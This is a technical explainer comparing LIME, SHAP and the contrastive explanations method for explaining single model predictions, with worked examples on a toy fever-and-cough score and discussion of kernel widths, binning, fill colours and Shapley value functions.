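# Explaining single predictions with LIME, SHAP and the contrastive explanations method: settings and comparison

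## What a local explanation is and the choices every method makes

Explainable artificial intelligence is the research field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. A local explanation is an account of why a model gave its output for one particular input, such as why a bank's model turned down one loan application or why a hospital's model rated one patient as high-risk. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. A feature is one item of the input, such as an applicant's income. A feature may have a large influence across the dataset and almost none on the prediction for a particular applicant, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) note in *Why Should I Trust You?*.

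Some models need no separate explanation. Anyone can follow the questions in a short decision tree to see how it reached an answer, although *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) points out that trees, rule lists and similar models become hard to follow as they grow. A random forest with a thousand trees is impractical to read, and so is a large neural network. People usually treat such a model as a black-box model, meaning they only give it inputs and read its outputs. A classifier outputs a class score for each possible class, often a probability. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training, without changing the model.

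A post-hoc explanation describes the model, even where the model is wrong about the patient. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate heavily with the outcome. A good explanation of a model trained on those data would list the ID number among the reasons for a prediction. A doctor reading it would spot the fault, because an ID number has no medical bearing on the outcome.

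LIME, SHAP and the contrastive explanations method all produce post-hoc local explanations. Each makes altered copies of the input (perturbed samples) and records how the model's output changes. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, returns the weights of a small linear model that imitates the black-box model near the input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which returns Shapley values from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the output over all possible orders of adding the features. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proposes the contrastive explanations method, which returns one set of present features that suffice for the predicted class and one set of absent features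 that would change the class if they appeared. The method was designed for neural networks, and its search uses the network's gradients (how fast each score changes with each input value), so it needs slightly more access than a strict black box allows.

Such explanations are easiest to find in use in finance. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that LIME and SHAP are the post-hoc methods credit-scoring researchers study most, and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes both as widely deployed in the industry. The models they explain are mostly ensembles of decision trees, which still outperform neural networks on typical credit data. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Credit Risk Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025), for instance, names three tree ensembles (random forests, XGBoost and LightGBM) as its black boxes and supports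 the decision on each applicant with a LIME chart. In clinical research, *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) presents LIME and SHAP as two ways to explain why a patient received a particular prediction.

Figures on how many firms do this are rougher. The Bank of England's survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms were already using AI. A summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, reports that 81% of the respondents who used AI also used some explainability method, most often feature importance (a general ranking of features) or Shapley values. Neither figure measures how often customers see an explanation.

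The methods suit large language models less well. LIME and SHAP work best with a model that takes a table of named features and returns one score. In *Managing explanations*, written for financial regulators, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) note that a large language model draws each next word partly at random, so its output may vary even when the input stays the same, and that there is a general lack of established methods for explaining what it generates.

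The same paper repeats an example from insurance supervisors, in which a company might use SHAP to tell a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The customer cannot tell from this whether the driving history raised or lowered the premium, or whose premium is the right one to compare it with.

### The fever and cough score

Lundberg and Lee used a toy model small enough to write out in full. It takes two yes-or-no features, fever and cough, and returns a sickness score. Some methods need a class as well as a number, so here a score of 4 or more counts as "high". The classes and patient B below are additions to the original, which had only patient A.

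| Fever | Cough | Score | Class | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | not high | |
| yes | no | 5 | high | B |
| no | yes | 5 | high | |
| yes | yes | 2 | not high | A |

Medically the score is odd. That is useful, because nobody can fill in the explanation from what they already know about illness.

Removing patient A's cough raises the score from 2 to 5, so the cough seems to lower the score by 3. Removing the fever instead has the same effect. By this measure both symptoms lowered A's score, yet A scores higher than a person with no symptoms. If we instead start from a person with no symptoms and add A's symptoms one at a time, their contributions depend on the order. If the fever is added first, it contributes +5 and the cough then contributes −3. If the cough is added first, the two numbers swap. The model treats the symptoms identically, so it provides no basis for choosing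 one order over the other.

Part of the difficulty is that the question "why 2?" is incomplete. It leaves out the foil, the alternative outcome in a question of the form "why this rather than that?". A scores 2 rather than 0 because A has symptoms, and 2 rather than 5 because A has one symptom too many. Both answers are true of the same patient and the same model, but having symptoms pushes the score up in the first and down in the second.

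Patient B's high class depends on the absence of a cough as well as on the fever. B has a score of 5, and fever is the only symptom. Patient A differs only in also having a cough, and A's class is not high. If B started coughing, the score would drop to 2, so an explanation that mentions only the fever is incomplete. Doctors routinely reason from absent symptoms too. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe a patient with cough, cold and fever but no sputum or chills, whom a doctor will most likely diagnose with flu rather than pneumonia. The patient's symptoms fit both diseases, so the doctor uses the absence of sputum and chills to tell them apart.

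An absence can also count against a prediction. In the picture Ribeiro and colleagues use to introduce LIME, a model predicts flu. Sneezing and headache support the prediction, and "no fatigue" is evidence against it. Dhurandhar and colleagues emphasize the difference between this and missing sputum, which supports a diagnosis of flu. They think a person who asks why the model predicted flu mainly wants to know what supports the prediction. That seems open to doubt. A loan applicant might also want to know what counted against the decision, if only to learn how close it was.

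### Four choices

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) sort 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, by three decisions: how the method removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it explains, and how it summarises each feature's influence. They argue that methods often differ only in minor, interchangeable settings of these three decisions. LIME and SHAP both explain the prediction, while some other methods explain the model's error, so the second decision does little to distinguish these two. The user still has to pick an output, because explaining patient A's score of 2 is a different task from explaining the class "not high". The contrastive explanations method complicates the scheme a little because it adds features as well as removing them. To compare these three methods, it helps to split the summary in two, which leaves four choices: the units of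 the explanation, the replacement for a removed feature, the form of the answer, and which changed inputs count and how much.

An explanation can use different units from the model's own features. A text classifier may work on word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that stand for words, and an explanation in those numbers would be hard for a reader to understand. LIME therefore uses an interpretable representation, such as which words are present in a text or which patches of similar neighbouring pixels are present in an image. The units limit what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Because the tone covers the whole picture, no list of patches can account for the label. Dhurandhar and colleagues found LIME hard to use on brain-activity data because they had no sensible way to divide the data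 into patches.

Even in this tiny example, the explanation for patient B depends on the choice of units. If the units are the symptoms that the patient has, B has only one, the fever, and the explanation cannot credit the missing cough. Lundberg and Lee require that a unit missing from the input receive an attribution, meaning a signed contribution to the output, of zero. If the unit is instead the answer to "cough?", then "no" is a value and can receive a nonzero attribution.

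The method must then replace the removed feature, because a model that expects two inputs will usually not run on one. Covert and colleagues found methods that insert a neutral value, methods that average over a distribution of values, and methods that avoid the problem by training a separate model for every subset of features. A neutral value is easy to choose for a word in a text, since the word count can be set to zero, but harder for an image patch. Ribeiro and colleagues grey the patch out, while Lundberg and Lee, writing a year later, describe LIME as replacing it with an average of the neighbouring pixels. Greying out a patch in a photograph of an overcast sky would remove very little. SHAP usually takes its replacement values from a set of reference rows, called the background data. The contrastive explanations method needs a value that carries no information, such as black in images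 of white handwritten digits on black. For colour images, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest the most prominent pixel value, such as the median.

No obvious value represents the absence of an applicant's income, since zero is a real and very unusual income. Symptoms also require a choice of comparison. Using "no" to represent the absence of a fever compares the patient with a healthy person, but in a ward where everyone has a fever, the natural comparison would be with another feverish patient.

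As for the form of the answer, the contrastive explanations method gives a sentence with two lists: the input belongs to this class because these features are present and because those are absent. LIME and SHAP give numbers, and Lundberg and Lee showed that the numbers fit into the same kind of formula:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … 

Each z is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is absent, each φ after the first is that unit's attribution, and φ₀ is a starting value. People can read a sum like this if it is short. Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of units with non-zero weights, arguing that nobody can take in hundreds of them. The sum cannot express a feature whose effect depends on another feature, and such effects make up almost all of the fever and cough score. The formula has only three adjustable numbers to match four rows of the table. If it gives 0 for the healthy person and 5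 for each single symptom, it must give 10 for patient A, who has both symptoms but a score of 2.

The formula will therefore be wrong for some inputs, and the remaining choice, which changed inputs count and how much, determines which ones. If the healthy person and the two single-symptom patients count but patient A's own row does not, φ₀ is 0 and each symptom gets +5. If the inputs that count are instead those within one change of A, namely patient A and the two single-symptom patients, φ₀ is 8 and each symptom gets −3, and the formula gives the healthy person a score of 8. Both calculations are correct, but a reader who sees only the attributions would learn from the first that fever raises the score and from the second that fever lowers it.

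LIME gives more weight to perturbed samples closer to the input, while in SHAP the weight depends on how many features are present. The contrastive explanations method searches for a small change that meets its condition instead of averaging, and it can penalise changed inputs that look unlike real data. The toy score has only four possible inputs, so anyone can check them all by hand. Thirty yes-or-no features give more than a billion, so a method with only black-box access has to work from a sample, and its answer depends partly on which inputs are drawn.

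## Running LIME and choosing its settings

LIME's small linear model is a surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the black-box model near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues define the surrogate model g as the one, within some family of simple models, that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black-box model, L measures how badly g imitates it, π sets how much each perturbed sample counts, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The definition would allow decision trees, with depth as the measure of complexity, but Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models and so does the standard software. L is then a weighted squared error, summed over the perturbed samples:

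L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each sample has two forms. The black-box model takes z as input, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which units of the interpretable representation are present. Ω is zero if g has at most K non-zero weights and infinite if it has more, so g can never have more than K.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write the input as a list of ones, one for each word, image patch or range of values.
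2. Draw perturbed samples by turning some of the ones into zeros. In the 2016 paper, LIME first picks at random how many units to keep and then which ones.
3. Turn each list back into a text, image or row of data, run the black-box model on it and record the output.
4. Give each sample the weight π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the input and σ is the kernel width.
5. Choose K units and fit the linear model to them.

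Finding the best K units exactly would mean trying every possible set. Ribeiro and colleagues instead use the lasso, a form of regression with a penalty that pushes more weights to exactly zero as it grows. They keep the K units whose weights are the last to reach zero, then refit those weights by ordinary least squares.

The software selects features differently. According to the LIME documentation, if the user asks for six features or fewer, it adds them one at a time. Above six, it fits all the features together and keeps those with the largest weights. Raising the limit from six to seven therefore changes the selection method and may drop some of the original six features. The final fit uses ridge regression, which penalises large weights but doesn't set them to zero.

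For a classifier, LIME explains the score of one class at a time. The documented default is class 1, whichever class the model predicted. If a bank's model codes "repaid" as 0 and "defaulted" as 1, a positive weight supports "defaulted", even for an applicant whom the model expects to repay.

The time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends on the number of samples and the speed of the model, not on the size of the dataset. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples. Explaining one image prediction by a large neural network took them about ten minutes.

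The main defaults are as follows.

| Setting | Tabular data | Images | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | More samples mean less random variation and more model calls |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 0.25 | A smaller width concentrates the fit on samples close to the input |
| Distance | Euclidean | cosine | Changes what a given kernel width means |
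| Units | quartile bins | patches of similar pixels | Changes what the explanation can express |
| Features kept | 10 | 100,000, in effect all | A lower limit gives a shorter list and a cruder surrogate |
| Sampling around the input | off | does not apply | Centres the sampled values on the input instead of the column mean |

### What the tabular version does with a row of data

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) mathematically analysed LIME's default software for tabular data in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The software first cuts each numerical column at its quartiles, the three values that split the training rows into four equal groups. An applicant's income therefore appears in the explanation as a range, such as "income between 21,000 and 34,000".

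To make a perturbed sample, the software picks one of the four bins for each column with equal probability. It then draws a value from a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges, using the mean and spread of the training rows in that bin. Each column in the sample is coded 1 if its value falls in the same bin as the applicant's and 0 otherwise.

The software draws each column separately, so the samples lose the correlations in the training data. For example, the black-box model might have to score a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. Few samples are also close to the applicant. With ten columns of four bins each, a sample has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the applicant's bin in every column, so 5,000 samples will almost certainly contain no match except the applicant's own row, which the software includes.

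The central theorem of Garreau and von Luxburg concerns what happens as the number of samples grows. If the model's outputs are bounded, the input lies within the range of the training data and there is no ridge penalty, the coefficients settle down to values that an explicit formula gives. The formula is bulky, but for the default weights it rearranges into something quite simple:

coefficient of a feature = (weighted average output of samples inside the input's bin for that feature) − (weighted average output of samples outside it)

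Omitting the ridge penalty matters little in normal use. Garreau and von Luxburg found virtually no difference between fits with and without it, given 5,000 samples and a kernel width that isn't tiny.

The theorem implies that if the black-box model ignores a feature, that feature's coefficient is zero apart from sampling noise. It also implies that if the model is linear, each coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that feature. But the sign of a coefficient is easy to misread. Suppose a credit score rises steadily with income. An applicant in the lowest income bin gets a negative coefficient for income, because samples in the other bins score higher on average. The coefficient compares this range of incomes with all the others, so it doesn't mean that more income lowers the score.

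The formula uses only the input's bins, so any two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, up to sampling noise. In the example above, applicants earning 21,500 and 33,900 would get identical explanations if their other columns matched, even if the model approved one and rejected the other. An applicant earning 34,100 is in the next bin and could get a very different explanation. LIME therefore looks stable under small changes to the input that don't cross a bin boundary. The surrogate also can't match the model's predictions throughout a bin unless the model is constant there.

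The choice of how many bins to use can reduce a feature's coefficient to zero even when the model depends on that feature. For example, suppose a column's training values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, the model is linear in that column, and the input's value is 1. With four bins, the input falls in the bin from 0 to 5, whose average is 2.5. The other three bins average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the model's slope. With five bins, the input falls in the bin from −2 to 2, whose average is 0. The other four bins also average 0, so the coefficient is zero however steep the slope is.

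Garreau and von Luxburg compared four bins with five on a linear model with ten features, and all ten coefficients fell to nearly zero with five bins. An odd number of bins is risky for any input value near the middle of its column. Quartiles avoid this problem when the data are symmetric, but skewed data could produce the same cancellation with four bins.

LIME can give misleading coefficients for models built from decision trees. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a tree on a two-feature function that was flat except for a single bump. For some inputs far from the bump, where the model's output did not change, LIME gave one feature a large coefficient because the input shared that feature's bin with the bump. They expect such artefacts to be less visible with many features, because inputs would share a bin with the bump less often.

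The documentation lists deciles (ten bins) and entropy-based bins as alternatives to quartiles. Narrower bins tie the explanation more closely to the input's actual value, but fewer samples then land in each of the input's bins. The user can also turn binning off. The option to sample around the input has an effect only when binning is off, because LIME otherwise draws values bin by bin. If both are off, LIME centres its samples on the column means, which may be far from an unusual applicant's values.

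### The kernel width

In the tabular version, D² is the number of columns in which the sample and the input fall in different bins. A sample just across a bin boundary therefore counts as equally distant as one at the far end of the column. The software computes the weight as exp(−D²/(2 × width²)), with a factor of 2 that the 2016 paper's formula lacks.

At the documented default width, a sample that shares no bin with the input still gets a weight of 0.41, against 1 for a sample that shares all of them. This holds for any number of columns, because the squared width grows in proportion to the largest possible D². A typical sample differs from the input in three quarters of its columns and gets a weight of about 0.51. The default explanation is therefore closer to a comparison across the whole dataset than the word "local" suggests. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*,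 also conclude that the default width is not truly local.

Sources disagree on LIME's default kernel width. The documentation and Shrestha and colleagues give 0.75 × √d for d columns. Garreau and von Luxburg give √(0.75 × d), which is about 15% larger, but their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), gives 0.75 × d. For the separate R version, Kopper's *LIME and Neighborhood* reports √d. With 20 columns, these formulas give 3.35, 3.87, 15 and 4.47 respectively. The phrase "default kernel width" therefore does not identify the calculation, so a report should give the number, the software version and the kernel formula.

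Kopper shows how much the width can matter, using a random forest trained on data in which one feature had a wave-shaped effect. Near the chosen input, the forest's output fell as the feature rose, and a width of 0.08 gave a slope of −4.5. A width of 2 gave a slope of +0.64 because the fitted line ran through several rises and falls of the wave. In another simulation, the feature had a slope of 5 up to a threshold and 0 beyond it. LIME recovered the correct slope only for widths between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Larger widths gave a slope closer to the average of the two, and smaller widths gave coefficients that varied greatly from run to run.

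Garreau and von Luxburg found sign changes with real data too. They trained a kernel regression model on measurements of wines and repeated LIME 100 times at each of many widths. The coefficient of one feature changed sign as the width grew, and the sampling noise was too small to explain the change. Their earlier paper had found that a simplified version of LIME dropped an important feature of a linear model at a width of 0.53. The later analysis shows that this cannot happen in the software's default version, where the width doesn't affect the limiting coefficients for a linear model.

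Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, tested a model that returned 1 only if two features were both above a threshold. When the second feature is below the threshold, changing the first has no effect, and a local explanation might be expected to reflect that. LIME's default settings gave the first feature much the same importance whether the second was above or below the threshold. Smaller widths showed the difference more clearly. Bladen and colleagues were proposing a rival method, but their finding is consistent with how LIME calculates its default weights.

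The advice on choosing a width conflicts. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths and consider the default adequate, because small widths lead to vanishing coefficients and erratic behaviour. Kopper recommends the smallest width at which the coefficients are still stable. The disagreement seems to be about the purpose of the explanation. A large width gives a repeatable comparison of this applicant's ranges with everyone else's. Finding out what would happen if this applicant's income changed slightly requires a small width, along with either many more samples or a way to draw them nearer the input. Bladen and colleagues note that no criterion for choosing the width on real data is widely accepted, although some variants of LIME try to automate the choice.

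### Patient A at different widths

The fever and cough score has only four possible inputs, so it needs no sampling. Patient A scores 2, a patient with one symptom scores 5, and a healthy person scores 0. Let w be exp(−1/(2 × width²)), the weight of a row that differs from A in one symptom. A's own row has weight 1, the two single-symptom rows have weight w each, and the healthy row has weight w². This calculation assumes that LIME draws all four rows equally often, and it ignores the ridge penalty.

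The rows with a fever score 2 and 5, with weights 1 and w, so their weighted average is (2 + 5w)/(1 + w). The rows without a fever score 5 and 0, with weights w and w², which gives 5/(1 + w). The coefficient for fever is the difference between the two:

(5w − 3)/(1 + w) = −3 + 8w/(1 + w)

The coefficient for cough is the same, because the model treats the symptoms identically.

| Kernel width | w | Coefficient of each symptom | Surrogate's score for A | Weighted R² |
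|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | −2.05 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 3.13 | 0.00 |
| 1.06 (default) | 0.64 | +0.13 | 3.22 | 0.00 |
| very large | 1.00 | +1.00 | 4.00 | 0.11 |

R² is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, here with each row counted by its weight. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the surrogate fits no better than a constant.

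The default width is just above the width where the sign changes. Removing either symptom raises the score by 3, but a user who ran LIME with its default settings would see two small positive bars and might conclude that both symptoms slightly raised the score, or that neither mattered much. With the 2016 paper's kernel, which has no factor of 2, the same width of 1.06 gives −0.67. The other published versions of the default, used in the software's formula, give +0.34, +0.56 and +0.50.

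The software returns the surrogate's R² and the surrogate's prediction for the input, both of which would reveal the problem. For A at the default width, the R² is 0.00 and the prediction is 3.22 instead of 2. The standard bar chart of weights is of little use without an estimate of the surrogate's fit. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users such an estimate, and warned that a linear surrogate may not be faithful where the model is highly non-linear even close to the input.

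However, a high R² is not enough to justify a choice of width. As the width shrinks towards zero, A's coefficients approach −3 and the R² approaches 1, because the healthy row, which the line fits worst, loses its weight faster than the others. Kopper makes the more general point that a narrow enough kernel can give high fidelity for almost any model, because hardly anything other than the input still has weight.

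At very small widths, the ridge penalty can shrink the coefficients almost to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg write that all coefficients go to zero as the width does, whereas the calculation for A, which leaves out the penalty, gives −3. With 5,000 samples and the software's standard penalty, the result is −0.89 at a width of 0.25 and −0.01 at a width of 0.2, because the single-symptom rows have so little weight that the penalty outweighs them. A row of near-zero bars at a small width may therefore result from the penalty rather than the features.

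The table of training rows that the user passes to LIME is in effect another setting, and it need not be the table that trained the model. For yes-no columns, the documentation says that LIME draws values at the rate they occur in the training data. Suppose one patient in five has a fever and one in five has a cough. Most samples will then have neither symptom. With the same model, patient and kernel, at the default width, each of A's coefficients rises from +0.13 to +2.76, with an R² of 0.54. If the symptoms were rarer still, the coefficients would approach +5, the contribution of a single symptom in a previously healthy person.

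For patient B, tabular LIME treats "cough: no" as a value, so it can attribute part of the score to the absence of a cough. With all four rows equally likely, a width of 0.5 gives +4.05 for the fever and +2.05 for the absence of a cough, which is a fair account of B's score of 5. At the default width, these values become +1.87 and −0.13, so the absence of a cough counts slightly against the high score, even though having a cough would lower the score.

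### Image patches and fill colour

For images, the user must choose how to divide the picture into patches and what to fill hidden patches with. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes the usual set-up, in which the quickshift algorithm groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches. LIME then hides a random selection of patches, with every combination equally likely, and fills each hidden patch with its average colour.

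If every pattern of hidden patches is equally likely, a picture with 50 patches will nearly always have 18 to 32 of them hidden. At the default width of 0.25, with cosine distance, a picture with half its patches hidden has a weight of about 0.50. The fit therefore mainly describes how the model behaves on pictures with about half their content missing. It may not describe what would happen if only one patch changed, depending on how the patches interact.

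Sokol and Flach give the example of a photograph that a neural network labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. They divided it into 11 patches, and LIME gave the two most important ones weights of about 0.4 and 0.3. With only the most important patch visible, the probability was still 77%. Showing the second patch as well raised it by only 4 points, to 81%, although its weight implies a rise of about 30 points. The two patches were next to each other and probably carried much of the same information, and a sum of separate weights cannot represent that overlap.

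The 77% depended on the fill colour. When Sokol and Flach hid the other patches in black instead of their average colours, the probability of "Eskimo dog" dropped to 9%, and the network's top prediction became "Siberian husky" at 59%. When they reran LIME with black fill on the same on-off patterns, the same two patches ranked highest, but in the opposite order.

Filling patches with their average colour leaves many outlines intact. In this photograph, the patches of snow became off-white areas that still looked like snow, so LIME could hardly have measured how much the snow mattered. A solid colour removes more, but it introduces shapes that may not have appeared in the network's training data, and using one assumes that no class is associated with that colour. Running LIME with two fill colours takes another 1,000 model calls at the default setting, and patches that stay important under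 both deserve more confidence than those that don't. The documentation gives no guidance on the fill colour, and its entry reads only "TODO".

By default, the software displays only the five patches with the largest positive weights. Patches with negative weights, which count against the predicted class, appear only if the user changes the display settings.

### Replacing the linear surrogate

A surrogate with one extra term, for the combination of symptoms, fits all four rows of the fever and cough score exactly:

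score = 5 × fever + 5 × cough − 8 × (fever and cough together)

The kernel width then no longer matters, but a reader has to combine two terms to see the effect of fever, instead of reading a single number. This is easy enough with two symptoms, but ten features have 45 possible pairs.

In 2020, Sokol and Flach proposed LIMEtree, which uses a shallow decision tree as the surrogate. It fits one tree to the scores of several classes at once, so the explanations for "Eskimo dog" and "Siberian husky" share the same structure. Standard LIME fits a separate linear model for each class, and these can be hard to reconcile.

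LIMEtree also guarantees that each leaf (an end point of the tree) matches the black-box model exactly for one picture. It finds the picture that reaches the leaf with the fewest hidden patches, runs the model on it, and replaces the leaf's prediction with the result. The model may still give different scores to other pictures that reach the same leaf. This guarantee of fidelity also requires a fixed fill rule, so that each on-off pattern corresponds to exactly one picture.

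More recent variants use more flexible surrogates. HF-LIME, from Shrestha and colleagues, uses multivariate adaptive regression splines, which add up pieces that stay at zero up to some threshold and then rise or fall in a straight line. It also samples directly from a region around the input instead of sampling widely and weighting the samples afterwards. Shrestha and colleagues tested it on five datasets with three kinds of black-box model and six kernel widths. Its root mean squared error, roughly the typical gap between the surrogate's prediction and the model's, was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's.

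Much of that gain comes from the sampling. The comparison included LEMON, an earlier method that samples near the input in the same way but keeps a linear surrogate. LEMON's error was already 47% below LIME's, and HF-LIME reduced it by a further 32%. The test somewhat favours both methods, since Shrestha and colleagues measured the error on points drawn by the same local scheme that the two methods use for fitting. Even so, LIME's errors were sometimes very large. On breast cancer data with a neural network, at the default width, LIME's error was 0.985 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. LEMON's was 0.228 and HF-LIME's was 0.287, so the more flexible surrogate did slightly worse there.

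NDT-LIME, which Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, proposed, starts from an ordinary decision tree fitted to the perturbed samples. It converts the tree into a small neural network with gradual transitions in place of yes-no splits, and then tunes the network to match the black-box model more closely. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos explained a neural network with four hidden layers on eight datasets. Their R² figures for four of them show how much the best surrogate depends on the model and data:

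| Dataset | Linear surrogate | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree had the best fit on seven of the eight datasets. On California Housing, an ordinary tree achieved most of the improvement, while on Ames Housing the plain linear surrogate beat both trees. It therefore seems sensible to fit the linear surrogate first and try something more flexible only if its R² is poor. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested in 2016 that an estimate of faithfulness could guide the choice between families of surrogates.

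Explanations from the flexible surrogate can also vary more between runs. On Digits, the average similarity between repeated explanations of the same input fell from 0.980 with the linear surrogate to 0.816 with the neural tree, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that this variation can increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. This doesn't help someone who runs the method once, because they can't tell whether they got that explanation.

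A better surrogate also doesn't guarantee a better explanation, because the user rarely sees the whole surrogate. HF-LIME gives each feature a single number by combining the coefficients of every piece that involves it. Shrestha and colleagues include pieces that are zero at the input, so a feature's number can reflect behaviour on the other side of a threshold from the input. The measured error is for the full spline model, and nobody measured how faithful the combined numbers are.

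NDT-LIME can report feature importances or a rule traced from the top of the tree to a leaf. Because the tree's splits are gradual, several leaves can contribute to a prediction, and a rule that follows one path omits the contributions of the other leaves. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos nevertheless hold that gradual splits don't obscure such rules. A linear surrogate may fit the model worse, but the weights shown to the user describe the surrogate fully, apart from its starting value.

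## SHAP: deciding what a missing feature means

Patient A's fever contributes +5 to the score if it comes first and −3 if it comes after the cough. SHAP takes the average of the two, so the fever gets +1, and by the same calculation the cough gets +1. A feature's contribution depends only on which features came before it, so the average over orders can also run over coalitions, which are subsets of features treated as known while the rest are treated as missing:

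φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every coalition S that leaves out feature i. Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number in the coalition, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For patient A's fever, the two coalitions are the empty one and the cough alone, each with a weight of ½. The result is ½(5 − 0) + ½(2 − 5) = 1. The number of coalitions doubles with each extra feature, so SHAP usually has to estimate the sum or use a shortcut for a particular kind of model.

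The value function is the rule that supplies v(S). Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide a payoff among players, where v(S) is what a group can earn without the others. A predictive model has no built-in value for a subset of features, so whoever produces the explanation has to decide what "missing" means.

### What the uniqueness theorem covers

Lundberg and Lee justify Shapley values by three properties:

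- **Local accuracy:** the starting value plus all the attributions equals the model's output for the input. For patient A, 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. LIME's surrogate, at its default width, gave A a score of 3.22.
- **Missingness:** a unit that is absent from the input gets an attribution of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, that feature's attribution does not fall.

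According to their theorem, only Shapley values satisfy all three properties within the class of additive explanations. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a gap in the theorem, because a method that always adds the features in one fixed order also has the three properties. If fever always comes first, for example, patient A gets +5 for the fever and −3 for the cough, which sum correctly to 2. The theorem therefore needs a fourth property, symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee had thought redundant. Symmetry requires that features that add the same amount to every coalition get equal attributions.

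That gap is easy to close. More seriously, the theorem takes the value function as given. Each value function has exactly one set of Shapley values, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer one value function to another. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of versions of Shapley values in use makes the uniqueness result meaningless as an argument for any of them.

### Three value functions

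Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three standard choices. The literature uses several names for each.

| Value function | How it calculates v(S) | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | Take the missing features from one reference row and run the model once | baseline Shapley, single-reference |
| Interventional | Take the missing features from each row of the background data in turn and average the outputs | marginal, random baseline |
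| Conditional | Average the model's output over the cases that share the input's known values | observational |

Patient B has a fever, no cough and a score of 5. If the baseline is a healthy person, B's answer to "cough?" is the same as the baseline's, so it contributes 0 and the fever gets the full 5. Now suppose the background data contain the four symptom patterns in equal shares. The average score is 3 with nothing known, 3.5 if we know only that B has a fever, and 2.5 if we know only that B has no cough. The attributions are then:

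fever: ½(3.5 − 3) + ½(5 − 2.5) = 1.5

absence of cough: ½(2.5 − 3) + ½(5 − 3.5) = 0.5

These add up to 2, the difference between B's score and the average score of 3. The next table gives the results for both patients under each of four backgrounds.

| Background | Starting value | A: fever | A: cough | B: fever | B: no cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One healthy person | 0 | +1 | +1 | +5 | 0 |
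| Four patterns in equal shares | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Each symptom in one person in five, independently | 1.68 | +0.16 | +0.16 | +3.36 | −0.04 |
| A ward where all have a fever and half have a cough | 3.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |

The attributions for patient A's symptoms change sign because A scores higher than a healthy person but lower than the average of the four patterns. On the ward, fever gets an attribution of zero for both patients because it doesn't distinguish them from anyone else there. Every row satisfies local accuracy, so checking that the attributions add up can't reveal an unsuitable background.

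In the last three backgrounds the two symptoms are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Conditional values over the same people would therefore equal the interventional ones. When features depend on each other, the two kinds of values usually differ.

### A feature the model never uses

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with a model that returns x1. A second feature, x2, always equals x1, and both are 1 half the time. The input to explain is (1, 1).

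| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when x2 alone is known. The interventional calculation sets x2 to 1 and draws x1 from the background, where it is 1 half the time. The conditional calculation uses only cases where x2 is 1, and x1 is also 1 in all of them. The interventional values are therefore 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2, while the conditional values are 0.25 for each.

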